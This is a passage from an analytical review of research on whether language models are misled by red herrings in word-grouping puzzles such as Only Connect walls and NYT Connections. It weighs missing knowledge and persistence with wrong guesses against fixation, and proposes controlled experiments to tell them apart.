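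The contestants played under different rules, though. They had a time limit, but they could guess repeatedly, and each correct guess left fewer clues to sort. A team that guessed a decoy group could see it fail and try something else, while GPT-4 had a single attempt without feedback. Some of the gap between 285 walls and 7 must come from the rules, but we can't tell from the study how much, because no model played under the contestants' rules.

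Some of GPT-4's errors had nothing to do with red herrings. In the run where it found 272 groups, 4.4% of its proposed groups were in the wrong format and 6.6% contained clues that were not on the wall.

Extra examples barely helped GPT-4, which found 239 groups with no examples, 272 with three and 249 with ten. Alavi Naeini and colleagues suggest that the model mainly learns the output format from an example, since knowing the connections on one wall is little use on the next. They add that clues in the examples may have acted as red herrings.

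In a second task, the model received each wall already sorted and had to name the four connections. Red herrings can hardly matter here, because nothing remains to be grouped. The contestants named about 80% of the connections. GPT-4 matched the official wording less than 15% of the time, but this test is harsh: "Made of rubber" is marked wrong if the official answer is "Made from rubber". GPT-4's best averages were between 41% and 45% on two softer measures, which give partial credit for shared words or similar meaning.

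Those averages aren't shares of correct answers, so they can't be compared directly with the contestants' 80%. For example, "Bridges in London" scored only 0.40 and 0.31 against "Thames bridges", though a quizmaster might well accept it. Still, GPT-4 seems to have had trouble explaining many of the groups it was given. It would probably have struggled to find those groups even on a wall without red herrings.

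### Two easier sets of walls

The first altered set, OCW-Randomized, consists of the mixed walls on which the embedding models did better. Each has one group from the original wall and three from other walls, and no word appears in two groups. Because the groups come from four different walls, any red herrings are accidental.

The second set, OCW-WordNet, uses WordNet, a database that sorts English words into sets of synonyms. The researchers looked up clues from the original walls, found sets with at least five synonyms, and picked four words from each. One group is "gibe", "shaft", "jibe" and "barb", all words for a cutting remark. For about 70 walls, the researchers could not find four groups this way, so they filled the gaps with common categories such as animals or furniture.

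The table gives the number of walls GPT-4 solved, with the number of groups it found in brackets.

| Examples in the prompt | Original walls | OCW-Randomized | OCW-WordNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 (239) | 59 (595) | 471 (1,926) |
| 1 | 4 (262) | 57 (644) | 304 (1,581) |
| 3 | 5 (272) | 62 (649) | 279 (1,537) |
| 5 | 7 (269) | 68 (655) | 298 (1,584) |
| 10 | 3 (249) | 55 (614) | 378 (1,742) |

GPT-3.5 also improved, from at most 2 solved walls to 17 on the randomized set and 428 on the WordNet set. Alavi Naeini and colleagues treat the three sets as having progressively fewer red herrings and take the rising scores as support for their hypothesis.

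### What mixing the groups changes

The randomized set is the better test because its groups come from the same pool of walls, so on average they require the same obscure knowledge. With five examples, GPT-4 solved 269 groups on the original walls and 655 on the randomized ones. The improvement can't be due to the groups being more familiar. Something about the other clues on the original walls made the groups harder to find, and red herrings are the obvious candidate.

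But mixing groups from different walls also makes their topics easier to tell apart. If all four groups on a wall consist of surnames, the solver needs to know exactly what links each set, even if no single name fits two groups. If one of those groups is moved to a wall with chemical terms, slang and film titles, the surnames stand out. A solver can then find the group without knowing the connection, so its higher score would not mean that it had been fixated on the original wall.

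The embedding model E5-base found 2.8 times as many groups on the randomized walls as on the originals, while GPT-4 found 2.4 times as many, although GPT-4 gained more groups in absolute terms (386 against 160). E5-base has no first idea to get stuck on, yet it still improved, so one would expect a similar rise from any solver that relies on similarity. GPT-4 may also have been fixated, but this comparison can't distinguish fixation from reliance on similarity.

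In its best run on the randomized set, GPT-4 still failed to solve 426 of the 494 walls (86%) and missed two thirds of the groups. Planted red herrings can't explain most of these failures, since the mixing had broken them up. GPT-4 solved 61 more walls than it had in the original set, or about one in eight of those it had failed. This gain may understate the harm from red herrings, because a wall can also contain a connection that GPT-4 can't identify, which leaves it unsolved even after the red herrings are removed.

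Nobody tested people on the mixed walls. Contestants would presumably do better on them too. Without human scores, the experiment can't show whether red herrings lower a model's score more than a person's, though the word "fixated" in the paper's title suggests they do.

### Why the synonym walls prove less

GPT-4 solved 471 of the 494 WordNet walls, but this is weak evidence about the effect of red herrings, because these walls also remove obscure knowledge and wordplay. A solver can see that "gibe" and "barb" mean much the same thing without having heard of Thomas Lord, the man behind the cricket ground. Solving these walls mostly requires recognizing similarity, and the embedding model MPNet, which solved none of the original walls, solved 256 of them. GPT-4's high score does confirm that it understood the task and could produce an answer in the right format.

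Oddly, GPT-4 did worse on these walls when it was given examples. It solved 471 with none, 304 with one, and 279 with three. The walls were the same each time and had no planted red herrings, so fixation on red herrings doesn't explain the drop.

A mental set seems no more likely to explain GPT-4's results than some quirk in how it handled the longer prompt. The examples could have worked like Luchins's practice problems, instilling habits that then misfired, which would be a kind of Einstellung effect. But in Crooks and McNeil's water jar experiments, more practice made people worse, whereas GPT-4 recovered to 378 walls with ten examples. GPT-3.5 mostly improved with examples, from 337 walls with none to 428 with ten, and with three examples it beat GPT-4 by 136 walls.

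Whatever the cause, GPT-4 solved 192 fewer walls when three examples were added to the prompt, while it had solved 61 more when the groups were mixed. Because a change in the prompt can move the score that much, it is risky to treat a difference between two datasets as a measure of one psychological effect.

### Changing a single word

A better experiment would replace one misleading word and keep everything else the same. On one Connections board, "Normal" belongs with "Dry", "Oily" and "Combination" but seems to go with "Standard" and "Benchmark". Replacing it with "Sensitive", another label from skin-care products, would remove a member of the false "status quo" group without changing the other fifteen words or any of the four themes. If a model solved the new board more often than the original, the other meaning of "Normal" would be the likely reason.

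Removing the red herring isn't the only possible reason for a higher score, because "Sensitive" might be a more obvious type of skin than the word it replaced. The researcher would therefore show the model each version of the group by itself and check that it names the theme equally often. Another control is to replace a word that isn't a red herring, such as changing "Oily" to "Greasy", to see how much any substitution changes the score. The experiment would need many pairs of boards, each shown in several word orders. People would have to solve them too, with nobody seeing both versions of a board.

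The two traps that Merino and colleagues distinguished, overlap words and false groups, would need separate sets of boards. One substitution is enough to remove an overlap word, but a false group has several members and may still mislead solvers after one is replaced. On the wall with "Churchill", "Marx" and "Castro", replacing "Churchill" with another animal from an advertisement still leaves two historical figures, and a solver might look for more. Replacing the members one at a time would show how many a false group needs to lower a model's score.

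*Wrong and More Confident* (2026) tested the effect of red herrings outside word puzzles, in a field experiment where language models took a graduate economics exam. Some versions of the tasks contained a red herring. It sharply lowered accuracy and the share of responses with correct reasoning, but hardly affected whether the models gave an explanation (92.4% of responses with the red herring, 93.2% without) or whether the explanation was coherent. Most wrong answers included a complete derivation, so a reader could not have spotted them by looking for missing steps.

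The effect can also be small. *MultiZebraLogic* (2025) uses logic puzzles in which the solver works out, for instance, who lives in which house. One red herring lowered the accuracy of o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, by about 1 percentage point, and five lowered it by about 3. On the largest puzzles, five lowered it by about 15 points, with a wide margin of error. These results don't transfer directly to connection puzzles, where the misleading word is also part of the answer, so the solver can't ignore it.

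### Mixed boards from the Times

Guerra-Solano, Li and Li (2025), in *Think Globally, Group Locally*, came closer to repeating the OCW experiment. They compared original boards from a collection of 511 published Connections puzzles with boards made of groups drawn at random from the same collection. Six models from 2023 and 2024 tried 300 boards of each kind. The models were prompted to answer immediately, so this test also left out written reasoning.

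The score gives partial credit by comparing each true group with the most similar group in the model's answer. For two groups of four words, the score is the share of words in common, so three right words out of four earn 0.75. This is lenient, since a random division of the board would average about 0.49 if each true group could be matched with the group most similar to it.

| Model | Original boards | Mixed boards |
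|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.707 | 0.813 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.642 | 0.708 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.531 | 0.594 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.577 | 0.584 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.610 | 0.606 |
| Aya 8B | 0.672 | 0.656 |

GPT-4 gained the most, while the three smallest models gained little or nothing. Wiley's baseball fans did worse because they knew more, but the scoring makes it hard to conclude that GPT-4 was similarly misled by false connections the smaller models missed. The scoring ignores surplus groups, so a model that lists more than four gets extra chances at a good match, and the paper's examples of such answers come from a small Llama model. That might also be why Aya, with 8 billion parameters, beat a Llama model nearly nine times its size on the original boards.

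Guerra-Solano and colleagues suggest that deliberate overlap between groups explains the lower scores on the original boards, and they describe it as the only difference between original and mixed boards. But random mixing also spreads the topics further apart, which is the same objection raised to OCW-Randomized. It also changes the balance of difficulty, because a published board has one group of each colour, while a mixed board may have three purple groups or none.

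They also tried to measure overlap directly. They gave GPT-4o-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, the words on a board and the true themes, and asked it to list every word that could fit each theme. They scored overlap as higher when the lists shared more words. They then compared GPT-4's results on mixed Times boards where an embedding program did better than chance. GPT-4 averaged 0.840 on the 181 boards with less overlap and 0.777 on the 44 with more.

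This comparison is in one way more convincing than the main one, because the researchers assembled all these boards by the same random method. Accidental red herrings were still associated with lower scores. However, the boards differed in their words and themes, and the measure detects only words that fit a second theme on the board, so it would miss a decoy like the historical figures, which matches none of the board's themes.

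### Pictures that show the wrong meaning

Much newer models have taken a version of Mednick's test in which every cue is misleading. *CREATE* (Yang, Jangra and Muresan, 2026) replaces the three cue words of each problem with photographs. Each cue word has one meaning that leads to the answer and another that is easy to photograph, and the photograph always shows the second. In one problem, photographs of an insect, a sidecar and a tool stand for "grasshopper", "sidecar" and "screwdriver", and the answer is "cocktail".

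The researchers gave 80 of the benchmark's 155 problems to 25 people, with five people on each problem and up to three attempts per person. On average the participants solved 22.8%. Of eleven models, only Claude Opus 5.5 beat the participants when simply asked for the shared concept. It solved 32.5%, and the next best model solved 12.5%. When the models received the cue words as text, every model improved by at least 30 percentage points, and Claude Opus 5.5 reached 90%.

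Unlike the altered OCW sets, this comparison keeps the problem and its answer the same. A model that solves the text version has evidently learned the link. The pictures add a second difficulty, though, because the model must identify the word each one stands for, and a photograph of a screwdriver could also suggest "tool" or "repair".

Yang and colleagues analysed 146 runs in which a model had correctly named all three words from the pictures before looking for the link. The models found the link in 26% of these runs, compared with 53% when they were given the same words as text. Failure to recognise the pictures can't explain that gap. The misleading meanings shown in the photographs might explain it, but so might a general weakness at reasoning when images are present. Testing the models on text that spelled out the misleading meaning ("grasshopper, the insect") would help to separate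 these explanations.

The wrong answers show that the pictures did steer the models at least some of the time. In 22.8% of their wrong answers, the models described what the photographs literally showed, compared with 8.9% of people's wrong guesses. One model, shown a Danish flag, a French horn and a bear claw, answered "Denmark" instead of "pastry". But the models answered every problem, while people could give up and did so on 37.5% of them, so a participant with only a literal idea may not have submitted it. Similarly, the students in Beda and Smith's experiments rarely submitted the red herrings that were slowing them down.

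The basic prompt also asked only for the shared concept. Claude Opus 5.5 answered the cocktail problem with "Things that are green", which is a reasonable answer to that question but a poor solution to Mednick's test. A more detailed prompt explained that the solver should look for another meaning of the cue words. With this prompt, Claude Opus 5.5's score rose from 32.5% to 52.5% and GPT-5.6 Sol's from 7.5% to 23.8%, though five of the eleven models did worse. The stronger models probably failed at first partly because they misunderstood the task.

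## Missing knowledge as a rival explanation

GPT-4 missed most of the groups on the *Only Connect* walls even when the red herrings were broken up, probably because it could not identify many of the links. That could also explain why a model chooses a decoy. A solver has to place all sixteen words, so if it does not recognise one of the true links, it will spread that group's words over the groups it does recognise. The decoy then appears in the answer even though it did not stop the solver from finding the true link.

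One Connections board has five words that suggest Christmas: "mistletoe", "reindeer", "snowman", "stocking" and "candy cane". The last belongs with things that have stripes. A solver fixated on Christmas might put "candy cane" in the Christmas group despite being able to recognise a set of striped things. A solver who never thinks of stripes has no more reason to leave out "candy cane" than any of the other four, so guessing will produce the same kind of wrong group four times in five.

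*Connecting the Dots* (Samadarshi, Mustafa and colleagues, 2024) reports that four of the five models tested made this mistake. The expected number would also be four if each model had dropped one of the five words at random.

### Five models with one attempt each

The researchers took 441 Connections puzzles, published between June 2023 and August 2024, from a website that lists the answers. They used three as examples in the prompt and tested the models on the other 438. The prompt also included tips from a Times article, a warning that there might be red herrings, and an instruction to explain each category before the final answer. The models could therefore reason in writing, unlike GPT-4 in the OCW experiment, but they had only one attempt at all four groups.

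A human judge then checked the explanation for every group a model found, and accepted it if it meant the same as the official theme. The group totals below are sums of the published scores.

| Model | Games solved, of 438 | Groups found, of 1,752 | Groups found and correctly explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 79 (18%) | 739 | 621 |
| GPT-4o | 65 (15%) | 652 | 533 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 47 (11%) | 530 | 424 |
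| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 24 (5%) | 459 | 344 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 21 (5%) | 402 | 325 |

These are models from 2024, and reasoning models have since scored much higher on the same game.

Some failures had nothing to do with knowledge or red herrings. In 17 games, Claude found exactly three groups because it had repeated or omitted a word. If it had grouped the four leftover words, it would have solved 96 games instead of 79.

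### Novices and regular players

People played under nearly the same conditions, with one attempt and no feedback, so this comparison is fairer than the one with the *Only Connect* contestants. Twelve novices shared 100 of the games, and five regular players played ten games each.

| Players | Average groups found | Games solved | Claude's average on the same games | Games Claude solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
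| Novices, 100 games | 1.37 | 18 | 1.52 | 12 |
| Experts, 50 games | 3.06 | 32 | 1.78 | 10 |

The paper's abstract ranks the novices above Claude, but the ranking depends on the measure. The novices solved more whole games than Claude, though they found fewer groups. They found no groups in 30 of the 100 games, compared with 17 for Claude.

Expert players presumably know about as many English words as novices do, so vocabulary probably doesn't explain the gap between them. Samadarshi and colleagues mention that people learn recurring kinds of category through frequent play, and an expert who has met many fill-in-the-blank themes will look for one. If that is why the experts did better, the novices lacked an idea of which links to try.

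The samples are too small to put much weight on this, though. Only five of the seventeen players were experts, and all seventeen were unpaid acquaintances of the authors. The puzzles had also already appeared in the Times, so the regular players may have seen some of them.

### Six kinds of link

To find out what the models were missing, three linguists labelled all 1,752 groups by the main type of knowledge each requires, using the majority label where they disagreed. Their agreement was substantial (a Fleiss kappa of 0.78, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance). The table lists the types of knowledge in order, from the one the models handled best to the one they handled worst.

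| Type of link | Groups | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic: synonyms, kinds of a thing, words with several senses | 1,045 | followers, lemmings, puppets, sheep (conformists) |
| Encyclopedic: facts about particular things in the world | 266 | Globe, Mirror, Post, Sun (newspapers) |
| Associative: things that go with a situation or share a loose trait | 137 | card, chocolate, heart, rose (Valentine's Day) |
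| Word form: sound, spelling or word parts | 44 | answer, two, wrist, wrong (silent "w") |
| Multiword expressions | 168 | American, fever, lucid, pipe (dream) |
| Form and meaning together | 92 | book, gram, in, tube (endings of social media names) |

No model both found and correctly explained as many as half of the groups of any type. Across all types, Claude did so for 35%.

The ranking looks like good evidence for missing knowledge, but some of the links depend on facts the models almost certainly had. Samadarshi and colleagues suggest that text from the web is full of semantic and encyclopedic facts, while the other links are more obscure and take step-by-step reasoning within the game. Yet any of these models could surely have identified Facebook, Instagram, LinkedIn and YouTube. A model that fails on "book", "gram", "in" and "tube" more likely didn't try adding something in front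 of each word than lacked the facts.

Every model got the semantic groups wrong more than half the time, and missing knowledge can't easily explain this either, since these groups mostly need ordinary meanings. But one misplaced word can spoil two groups. If a model doesn't see that "candy cane" belongs with the striped things and puts it with the Christmas words, it gets both groups wrong, even though it recognised the Christmas theme. So a low success rate for one type of link may reflect gaps in knowledge of another type. The rates measure how often models completed a group on a full board, not how often they knew the link.

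### Red herrings in the error analysis

Samadarshi and colleagues say that mistakes caused by red herrings often involve associative links. They give two example boards but don't count how many failures involved a red herring, so we can't tell from their results what share of the errors the fixation account would have to explain.

One of the boards is the Christmas puzzle. The other contains "whole", "skim" and "soy", which belong to three different groups: kinds of numbers, words for touching lightly, and sauces in Chinese cooking. Gemini 1.5 Pro grouped them as "Milk" with a fourth word that did not fit. On other boards with such a decoy, most of the models gave similar justifications.

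The milk board looks more like fixation than the Christmas board does. Whole numbers and soy sauce are hardly specialist knowledge, and the ill-fitting fourth word should have been a warning. But Gemini had to submit four groups of four, so missing even one of the true links would have left it with words that had no good place to go. We would need to know whether it recognised the kinds of numbers when shown them together.

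### Right groups with the wrong reason

The explanations do give some evidence of links a model doesn't know, because it can find a group without knowing what connects it. Claude found 739 groups but explained only 621 of them correctly. It got the other 118 right for a wrong reason or no clear reason. Samadarshi and colleagues also calculated the share of correct explanations in each game, which averaged 0.87 for Claude, 0.84 for GPT-4o and between 0.76 and 0.82 for the other three models. They treat this share as a measure of how often models find groups by chance.

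Many of these correct groups probably came from elimination rather than chance. Once a model has three correct groups, the last four words must form the fourth, whether or not the model can explain the link. Claude solved 79 games completely but named all four links in only 23 of them. Each of the other 56 games had at least one correct group with a wrong explanation, so these games account for at least 56 of the 118 such groups. The other models show the same pattern, naming all four links in between 24% and 31% of the games they solved.

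Claude failed to name at least one link on 71% of the boards it got entirely right, which is stronger evidence for missing links than the ranking by type. Missing links were presumably at least as common on the boards it failed. The figure depends on how strictly a human judge decided what counts as the same theme, but only a very large correction would make missing links rare.

Missing links didn't necessarily cause the wrong answers. A solver who doesn't know one link can still solve the puzzle if the other three groups are secure, as Claude's 56 games show. Not knowing a link leads to errors when the unexplained words also fit elsewhere on the board, as red herrings do. Both explanations can therefore be true of the same error, because the model may not know the link between words that also seem to fit another group.

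### Puzzles in five languages

Researchers can also vary knowledge more directly, by changing a puzzle's language or the culture it draws on. Guerra-Solano and colleagues did this alongside their experiment with mixed boards from the Times. They asked volunteers to write groups of four words in English, Spanish, Chinese, Hindi and Arabic, some about their own culture and some not. Some of the Chinese groups came from online sources or a chatbot, and the researchers checked those by hand. The final set had 265 groups, 40 to 80 per language. The volunteers then translated the non-English groups into English, word for word where no direct equivalent existed.

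The researchers built each board by drawing four groups at random from one language's collection, and tested the same six models on 300 boards of each kind. These boards had no deliberate red herrings, though some words overlapped by accident. The scores give partial credit, as before. In the table, the first number is for the original language and the second is for the English translation.

| Groups written in | GPT-4 | Llama 3.1 70B | Mistral 7B |
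|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 0.892, 0.920 | 0.830, 0.860 | 0.565, 0.677 |
| Chinese | 0.971, 0.935 | 0.954, 0.944 | 0.771, 0.825 |
| Hindi | 0.963, 0.964 | 0.942, 0.957 | 0.497, 0.927 |
| Arabic | 0.877, 0.957 | 0.823, 0.916 | 0.612, 0.789 |
| English | 0.943 | 0.886 | 0.790 |

Translation into English raised the score in 17 of the 18 comparisons for Spanish, Hindi and Arabic. The exception was Llama 3 8B, which did slightly better in Arabic than in English. For Chinese, translation lowered the scores of four of the six models. The most striking change was in Hindi, where Mistral's score nearly doubled when the same groups appeared in English. So a model can do very badly on this kind of puzzle without any planted red herring, just because it handles the words poorly.

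Not all of that is missing knowledge. The three smallest models had a limit of 512 tokens, and Hindi usually takes more tokens per word than English, so some answers may have been cut short. Translation can also change which words overlap, since a word that is ambiguous in Arabic may not be in English.

The results by culture are easier to interpret. Averaged over the nine sets of groups, every model did worse on groups about a particular culture, by between 0.032 for GPT-4 and 0.086 for Mistral. But in the English set, five of the six models did slightly better on the cultural groups, which covered topics such as American holidays. The gap was largest in Spanish, ranging from 0.098 to 0.182. The Spanish cultural groups included characters from *Don Quixote* and the Mexican television comedy *El Chavo del Ocho*, and translating the groups into English barely changed the gap.

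If the models' only problem had been reading Spanish, translation should have narrowed that gap. They seem instead to have had less knowledge of the subjects. But the collection had only 27 cultural groups in Spanish, and each must have appeared on many boards, so a few unfamiliar topics could have produced much of the difference.

Guerra-Solano and colleagues also sorted their groups into general knowledge, cultural knowledge and linguistic links. The averages fell in that order for every model, from 0.954 to 0.937 to 0.916 for GPT-4. (The paper's text gives the fall as 20%, but its table shows falls of 4% to 14%.) This seems to contradict Samadarshi and colleagues, who found semantic links the easiest, but the two studies classified links differently. Guerra-Solano and colleagues put synonyms in the same class as idioms, slang and wordplay.

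On their mixed boards from the Times, GPT-4 still did worst on purple groups, even though random mixing breaks up most planted red herrings, so the links in purple groups are harder in themselves. GPT-4 scored 0.904 on yellow groups, 0.876 on green, 0.805 on blue and 0.702 on purple. It named the theme of a purple group 36.5% of the time, compared with just over 50% for each of the other colours. An embedding program graded the themes, and its grades matched human ones only moderately well, but the drop for purple is large.

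### Asking for the link by itself

A simple test could separate the two explanations. Whenever a model chooses a decoy, the researcher starts a new conversation, shows it the four words of a true group that the decoy broke up, and asks what they have in common. If the model names the link, it had the knowledge it needed.

One board in Samadarshi and colleagues' paper would work well as a test for missing knowledge. "Likes", "followers", "shares" and "insults" suggest things people do on social media, but "likes" and "insults" belong with "apartment" and "shovels", as possible meanings of "digs". If a model submits the social media group, showing it only "likes", "insults", "apartment" and "shovels" would test whether it can come up with "digs".

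| On the full board | Names the link when shown the four words | Cannot name the link |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses the decoy | The knowledge was there, and something about the board kept the model from using it | The missing link is enough to explain the error |
| Finds the true group | No failure to explain | The model probably used elimination or similarity |

The top left cell is the one that matters for fixation, but it doesn't prove it. A model might name "digs" at once and still fail to find that group on a board with no decoy, because there are too many combinations to search. To rule this out, the researcher would have to repeat the puzzle with the decoy removed and everything else unchanged. If the model then finds the group it could already name, the decoy is the best remaining explanation for the earlier failure.

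The naming step needs its own control, because a language model will usually offer some theme for any four words. To see how readily the model invents a link, the researcher can include sets of four that have no intended one and allow the model to say so. The grading has to accept different wordings, or it will count correct answers as missing knowledge. A decoy can also take words from several groups, as "Milk" did. The researcher should ask about each group, because recognising any one of them could have given the model a reason to abandon the decoy.

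Skipping the test and relying on intuition is risky. The skin types on the board from Loredo Lopez and colleagues are all everyday words, but a small model might not know the skincare sense of "combination".

Samadarshi and colleagues did not run this test, which concerns the groups a model missed, because they judged explanations only for groups it had found. Alavi Naeini and colleagues had GPT-4 do both the sorting and the naming task on the *Only Connect* walls. But we can't determine from its averages whether the links it failed to name belonged to the groups it failed to find. That would require matching its answers on the two tasks group by group.

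Yang and colleagues came closer to ruling out missing knowledge with their picture version of Mednick's test. Claude Opus 5.5 failed some problems when given misleading photographs, but it could solve most of those problems as text. The problems involve no sorting, so the result doesn't carry over to connection puzzles. But it shows that a current model can miss a link it is able to find, which a low score alone can't show.

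## Persisting with a wrong first guess

Fixation in the strict sense means keeping a grouping after learning that it is wrong. The turn-by-turn format can reveal it.

### Success rates after the first guess

Todd and colleagues had GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo play 250 Connections puzzles this way, three times each, with up to five wrong guesses per game. After each guess, the model received the game's reply (correct, nearly correct or incorrect), the words still on the board and the conversation so far. After a wrong guess, the prompt also included an instruction, in capital letters, not to repeat an earlier guess.

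GPT-4 Turbo solved 29.2% of its games, and 38.93% with a chain-of-thought prompt. The researchers then sorted the games by their first guess, counting a guess as nearly correct if it had three words from one group.

| Share of games solved when the first guess was | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4 Turbo, chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 15.98% | 50.56% | 58.11% |
| Nearly correct | 4.79% | 13.70% | 23.08% |
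| Incorrect | 1.16% | 2.40% | 14.41% |

Todd and colleagues attribute part of the drop to "rabbit holes", in which a model uses up its guesses on a single nearly correct group. They don't count these games, so we can't tell how common they were. On the board with five Christmas words, for instance, a model might leave out "snowman", then "stocking", then "reindeer". Each guess would be one word off because it would still include "candy cane".

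The model is persisting with a correct idea here, since the board does have a Christmas group, and after a nearly correct guess it makes sense to keep the theme and swap a word. If the model has five candidates, it would find the right four by its fifth guess at the latest, though it could use up four of its five mistakes on the way. If it has no fifth candidate in mind, swapping is very unlikely to work, because a full board offers 48 ways to change one word and only one of them is right. A good player would leave the group for a while and look for another group that one of its words fits.

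Rabbit holes don't readily explain the lowest rates in the table either, because rabbit holes start from a nearly correct group, and GPT-4 Turbo did much worse when its first guess was further off.

### Why a wrong first guess also marks a harder puzzle

A model is more likely to start with a wrong guess on a puzzle that is hard for it, and it would probably fail that puzzle anyway. Suppose that half the puzzles are easy for a model and half are hard, and that it solves 90% of the easy ones and 10% of the hard ones. Suppose also that its first guess is right on 80% of the easy puzzles and 20% of the hard ones, and has no effect on the rest of the game. Even with no persistence, the model would then solve 74% of the games that began with a correct guess and only 26% of the others.

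A correct first guess also makes the rest of the puzzle easier. The model then has to find three groups among twelve words and has all its allowed mistakes left, while after a wrong guess it still has to find four groups among sixteen words, with one fewer mistake allowed.

Todd and colleagues had each model play every puzzle three times, so they could have partly checked this by comparing games in which the same model began the same puzzle with different guesses. There may have been few such games, because they set the models to always choose the most likely next word, although OpenAI's models still varied a little.

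The published rates allow a rough check on what the chain of thought changed. GPT-4 Turbo's overall success rate is the average of its success rates after each of the three sorts of first guess, weighted by how often each sort occurred. Without a chain of thought, the overall rate was 29.2%, which means the first guess must have been correct in 42% to 56% of games. With a chain of thought, the range is 45% to 56%. If the mix of first guesses had stayed the same, the higher success rates after each sort would still have added about 9 of the 9.7 points that the model gained.

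So the chain of thought helped mainly after the first guess. The model may have given up wrong groups more easily, or it may simply have become better at finding groups, since success also rose after a correct first guess, when it had nothing to give up. The benefit disappeared when GPT-4 Turbo had to submit all four groups together, with retries. It then solved 25.56% of the puzzles without a chain of thought and 23.46% with one.

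### Forcing a wrong start

An experimenter can separate persistence from puzzle difficulty by choosing the model's first guess. Using puzzles that the model solves in nearly every run, the experimenter writes a decoy group into the transcript as the model's first guess, adds the game's true reply, and lets the model continue. In the comparison runs, the model starts with an empty transcript and is allowed one fewer mistake.

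The wrong guess rules out one set of four words, so a model that used the feedback properly would do at least as well with the guess in its transcript as without it. If the model did worse, the guess would be the cause. Further runs could begin with four unrelated words instead of a decoy, to test whether a tempting group hurts performance more than any other mistake.

Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) did something similar with mathematics in *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning*. They took problems that a small reasoning model solved in at least 121 of 128 attempts. For each problem, they cut one of the rare failed attempts off partway and had the model continue from there. The model recovered less often as the piece of failed reasoning got longer, and its success rate tended to fall towards zero. They picked the length that brought success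 closest to 50%, so that figure doesn't measure how harmful a typical wrong start is. But the model almost always solved these problems when it started afresh, so their difficulty can't explain the fall.

They then trained the model on these bad starts. Its average score on five mathematics tests rose from 40.6% to 44.5%, while training on the same problems without the bad starts left it at 40.7%. The trained model also recovered better from misleading beginnings, but strayed a little more from correct ones. Training therefore seems able to change at least part of a model's tendency to stick to a wrong start.

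Larger models have the same weakness. In *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?* (2025), Yang, Lee and colleagues inserted wrong reasoning into the thinking of models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, and accuracy fell sharply. Adding "But wait, let me think again" after the wrong reasoning helped a lot, but the models still did worse than when they solved the problem from scratch.

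No one told the model in either experiment that its start was wrong. The experiments show that a bad start can hurt performance by itself, but they leave open how a model behaves once it has been corrected.

### Repeating an answer that has just failed

In *Feedback Friction*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave a model advice whenever it answered a question wrongly. A second model that had the right answer wrote the advice without giving the answer away, and the first model tried again, up to ten times in all. All the tested models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended thinking, improved over the first few tries and then levelled off below the score they could have reached by using all the advice.

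The clearest evidence comes from the multiple-choice questions, where the models often kept returning to one or two options that the feedback had already ruled out. Missing knowledge can explain a wrong first choice but not these repeats, because a solver who knew nothing about the subject could still get every question right eventually by eliminating the options that had failed. Explicitly excluding the earlier wrong answers raised scores, but not to the researchers' target.

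A model may repeat a wrong guess without being fixated on it, because language models tend to reproduce text already in their input, and a failed answer usually stays in the conversation. In *Feedback That Backfires*, Gumaan (2026) measured this tendency in six small models that issued commands to software tools or repaired programs. He wrote the failed actions himself by altering the correct ones in a fixed way. If he had used each model's own errors, the larger models would have faced harder items, because they tend to get the easier ones right.

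When the model chose among four possible actions, the probability it gave to one of them rose from 0.06 before it tried the action to 0.54 after it saw the action fail. Gumaan then replaced the error message with an acknowledgement that did not reveal whether the action had worked. Most of the increase remained, and he attributes 83% of it to the action's text being in the conversation.

Telling the model not to repeat the action didn't help. Deleting the failed attempt made exact repeats more common, because the model was back in the same situation and tended to produce the same answer. Describing the failure without the action's wording removed 76% of the effect. The models tested had at most 1.7 billion parameters, and the larger ones copied less, so GPT-4 Turbo may have copied much less. Still, Todd and colleagues kept every failed guess in the conversation and relied on an instruction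 not to repeat it. If describing a wrong guess without listing its words shortened the rabbit holes, copying would explain them better than fixation.

### Whether one-away hints help

More informative feedback should make it easier to abandon a wrong group. Loredo Lopez and colleagues tested this by giving their three formats to six models and three people. In the two formats with several attempts, the game ended at the fourth mistake. Each model played 100 medium-difficulty puzzles, while each person played 50 in the single-attempt format and 25 in each of the others.

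The first column of the table gives the share of whole puzzles solved, and the other two give the share of groups found.

| Player | Single attempt | Several attempts, no hints | Several attempts, hints |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 39.33% | 56% | 60.67% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11% | 36.75% | 40.25% |
| GPT-4o | 8% | 45% | 33.75% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 7% | 35.5% | 34.75% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 5% | 30.5% | 31.5% |
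| GPT-4 | 4% | 35.5% | 32.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 1% | 23.75% | 28.5% |

Loredo Lopez and colleagues conclude that people and models use hints in fundamentally different ways. They call people's improvement with hints significant, but the tests they describe compare people with the best model and the top two models with each other, not performance with and without hints.

The human gain is 14 more groups out of 300, from only three people. The three formats add up to 100 puzzles per person, so the players probably saw different puzzles with hints than without. A few easier puzzles could explain the whole difference.

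GPT-4o's fall is larger, from 180 groups to 135 out of 400. Hints might have caused this by encouraging the model to keep three words and use its remaining guesses to change the fourth, but the published results don't include the sequence of guesses needed to check. The other models give little evidence that hints do harm. Three of the six did better with hints and three did worse, with an average change of about one percentage point. When six models are each scored twice, one model's score may well change a lot by chance.

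One published game also shows how little a hint can help. GPT-4 had eight words left, four of them skin types, and grouped "Kent", "Mass", "Mary" and "Combination" as religious terms. The game replied "One Away" and would have ended after one more mistake. This hint cut the number of other possible ways to divide the words into two groups of four from 34 to 16. To choose among those, GPT-4 still had to see that "Combination" was a skin type or that "Wash" went with "Kent", "Mass" and "Mary" as short forms of American states.

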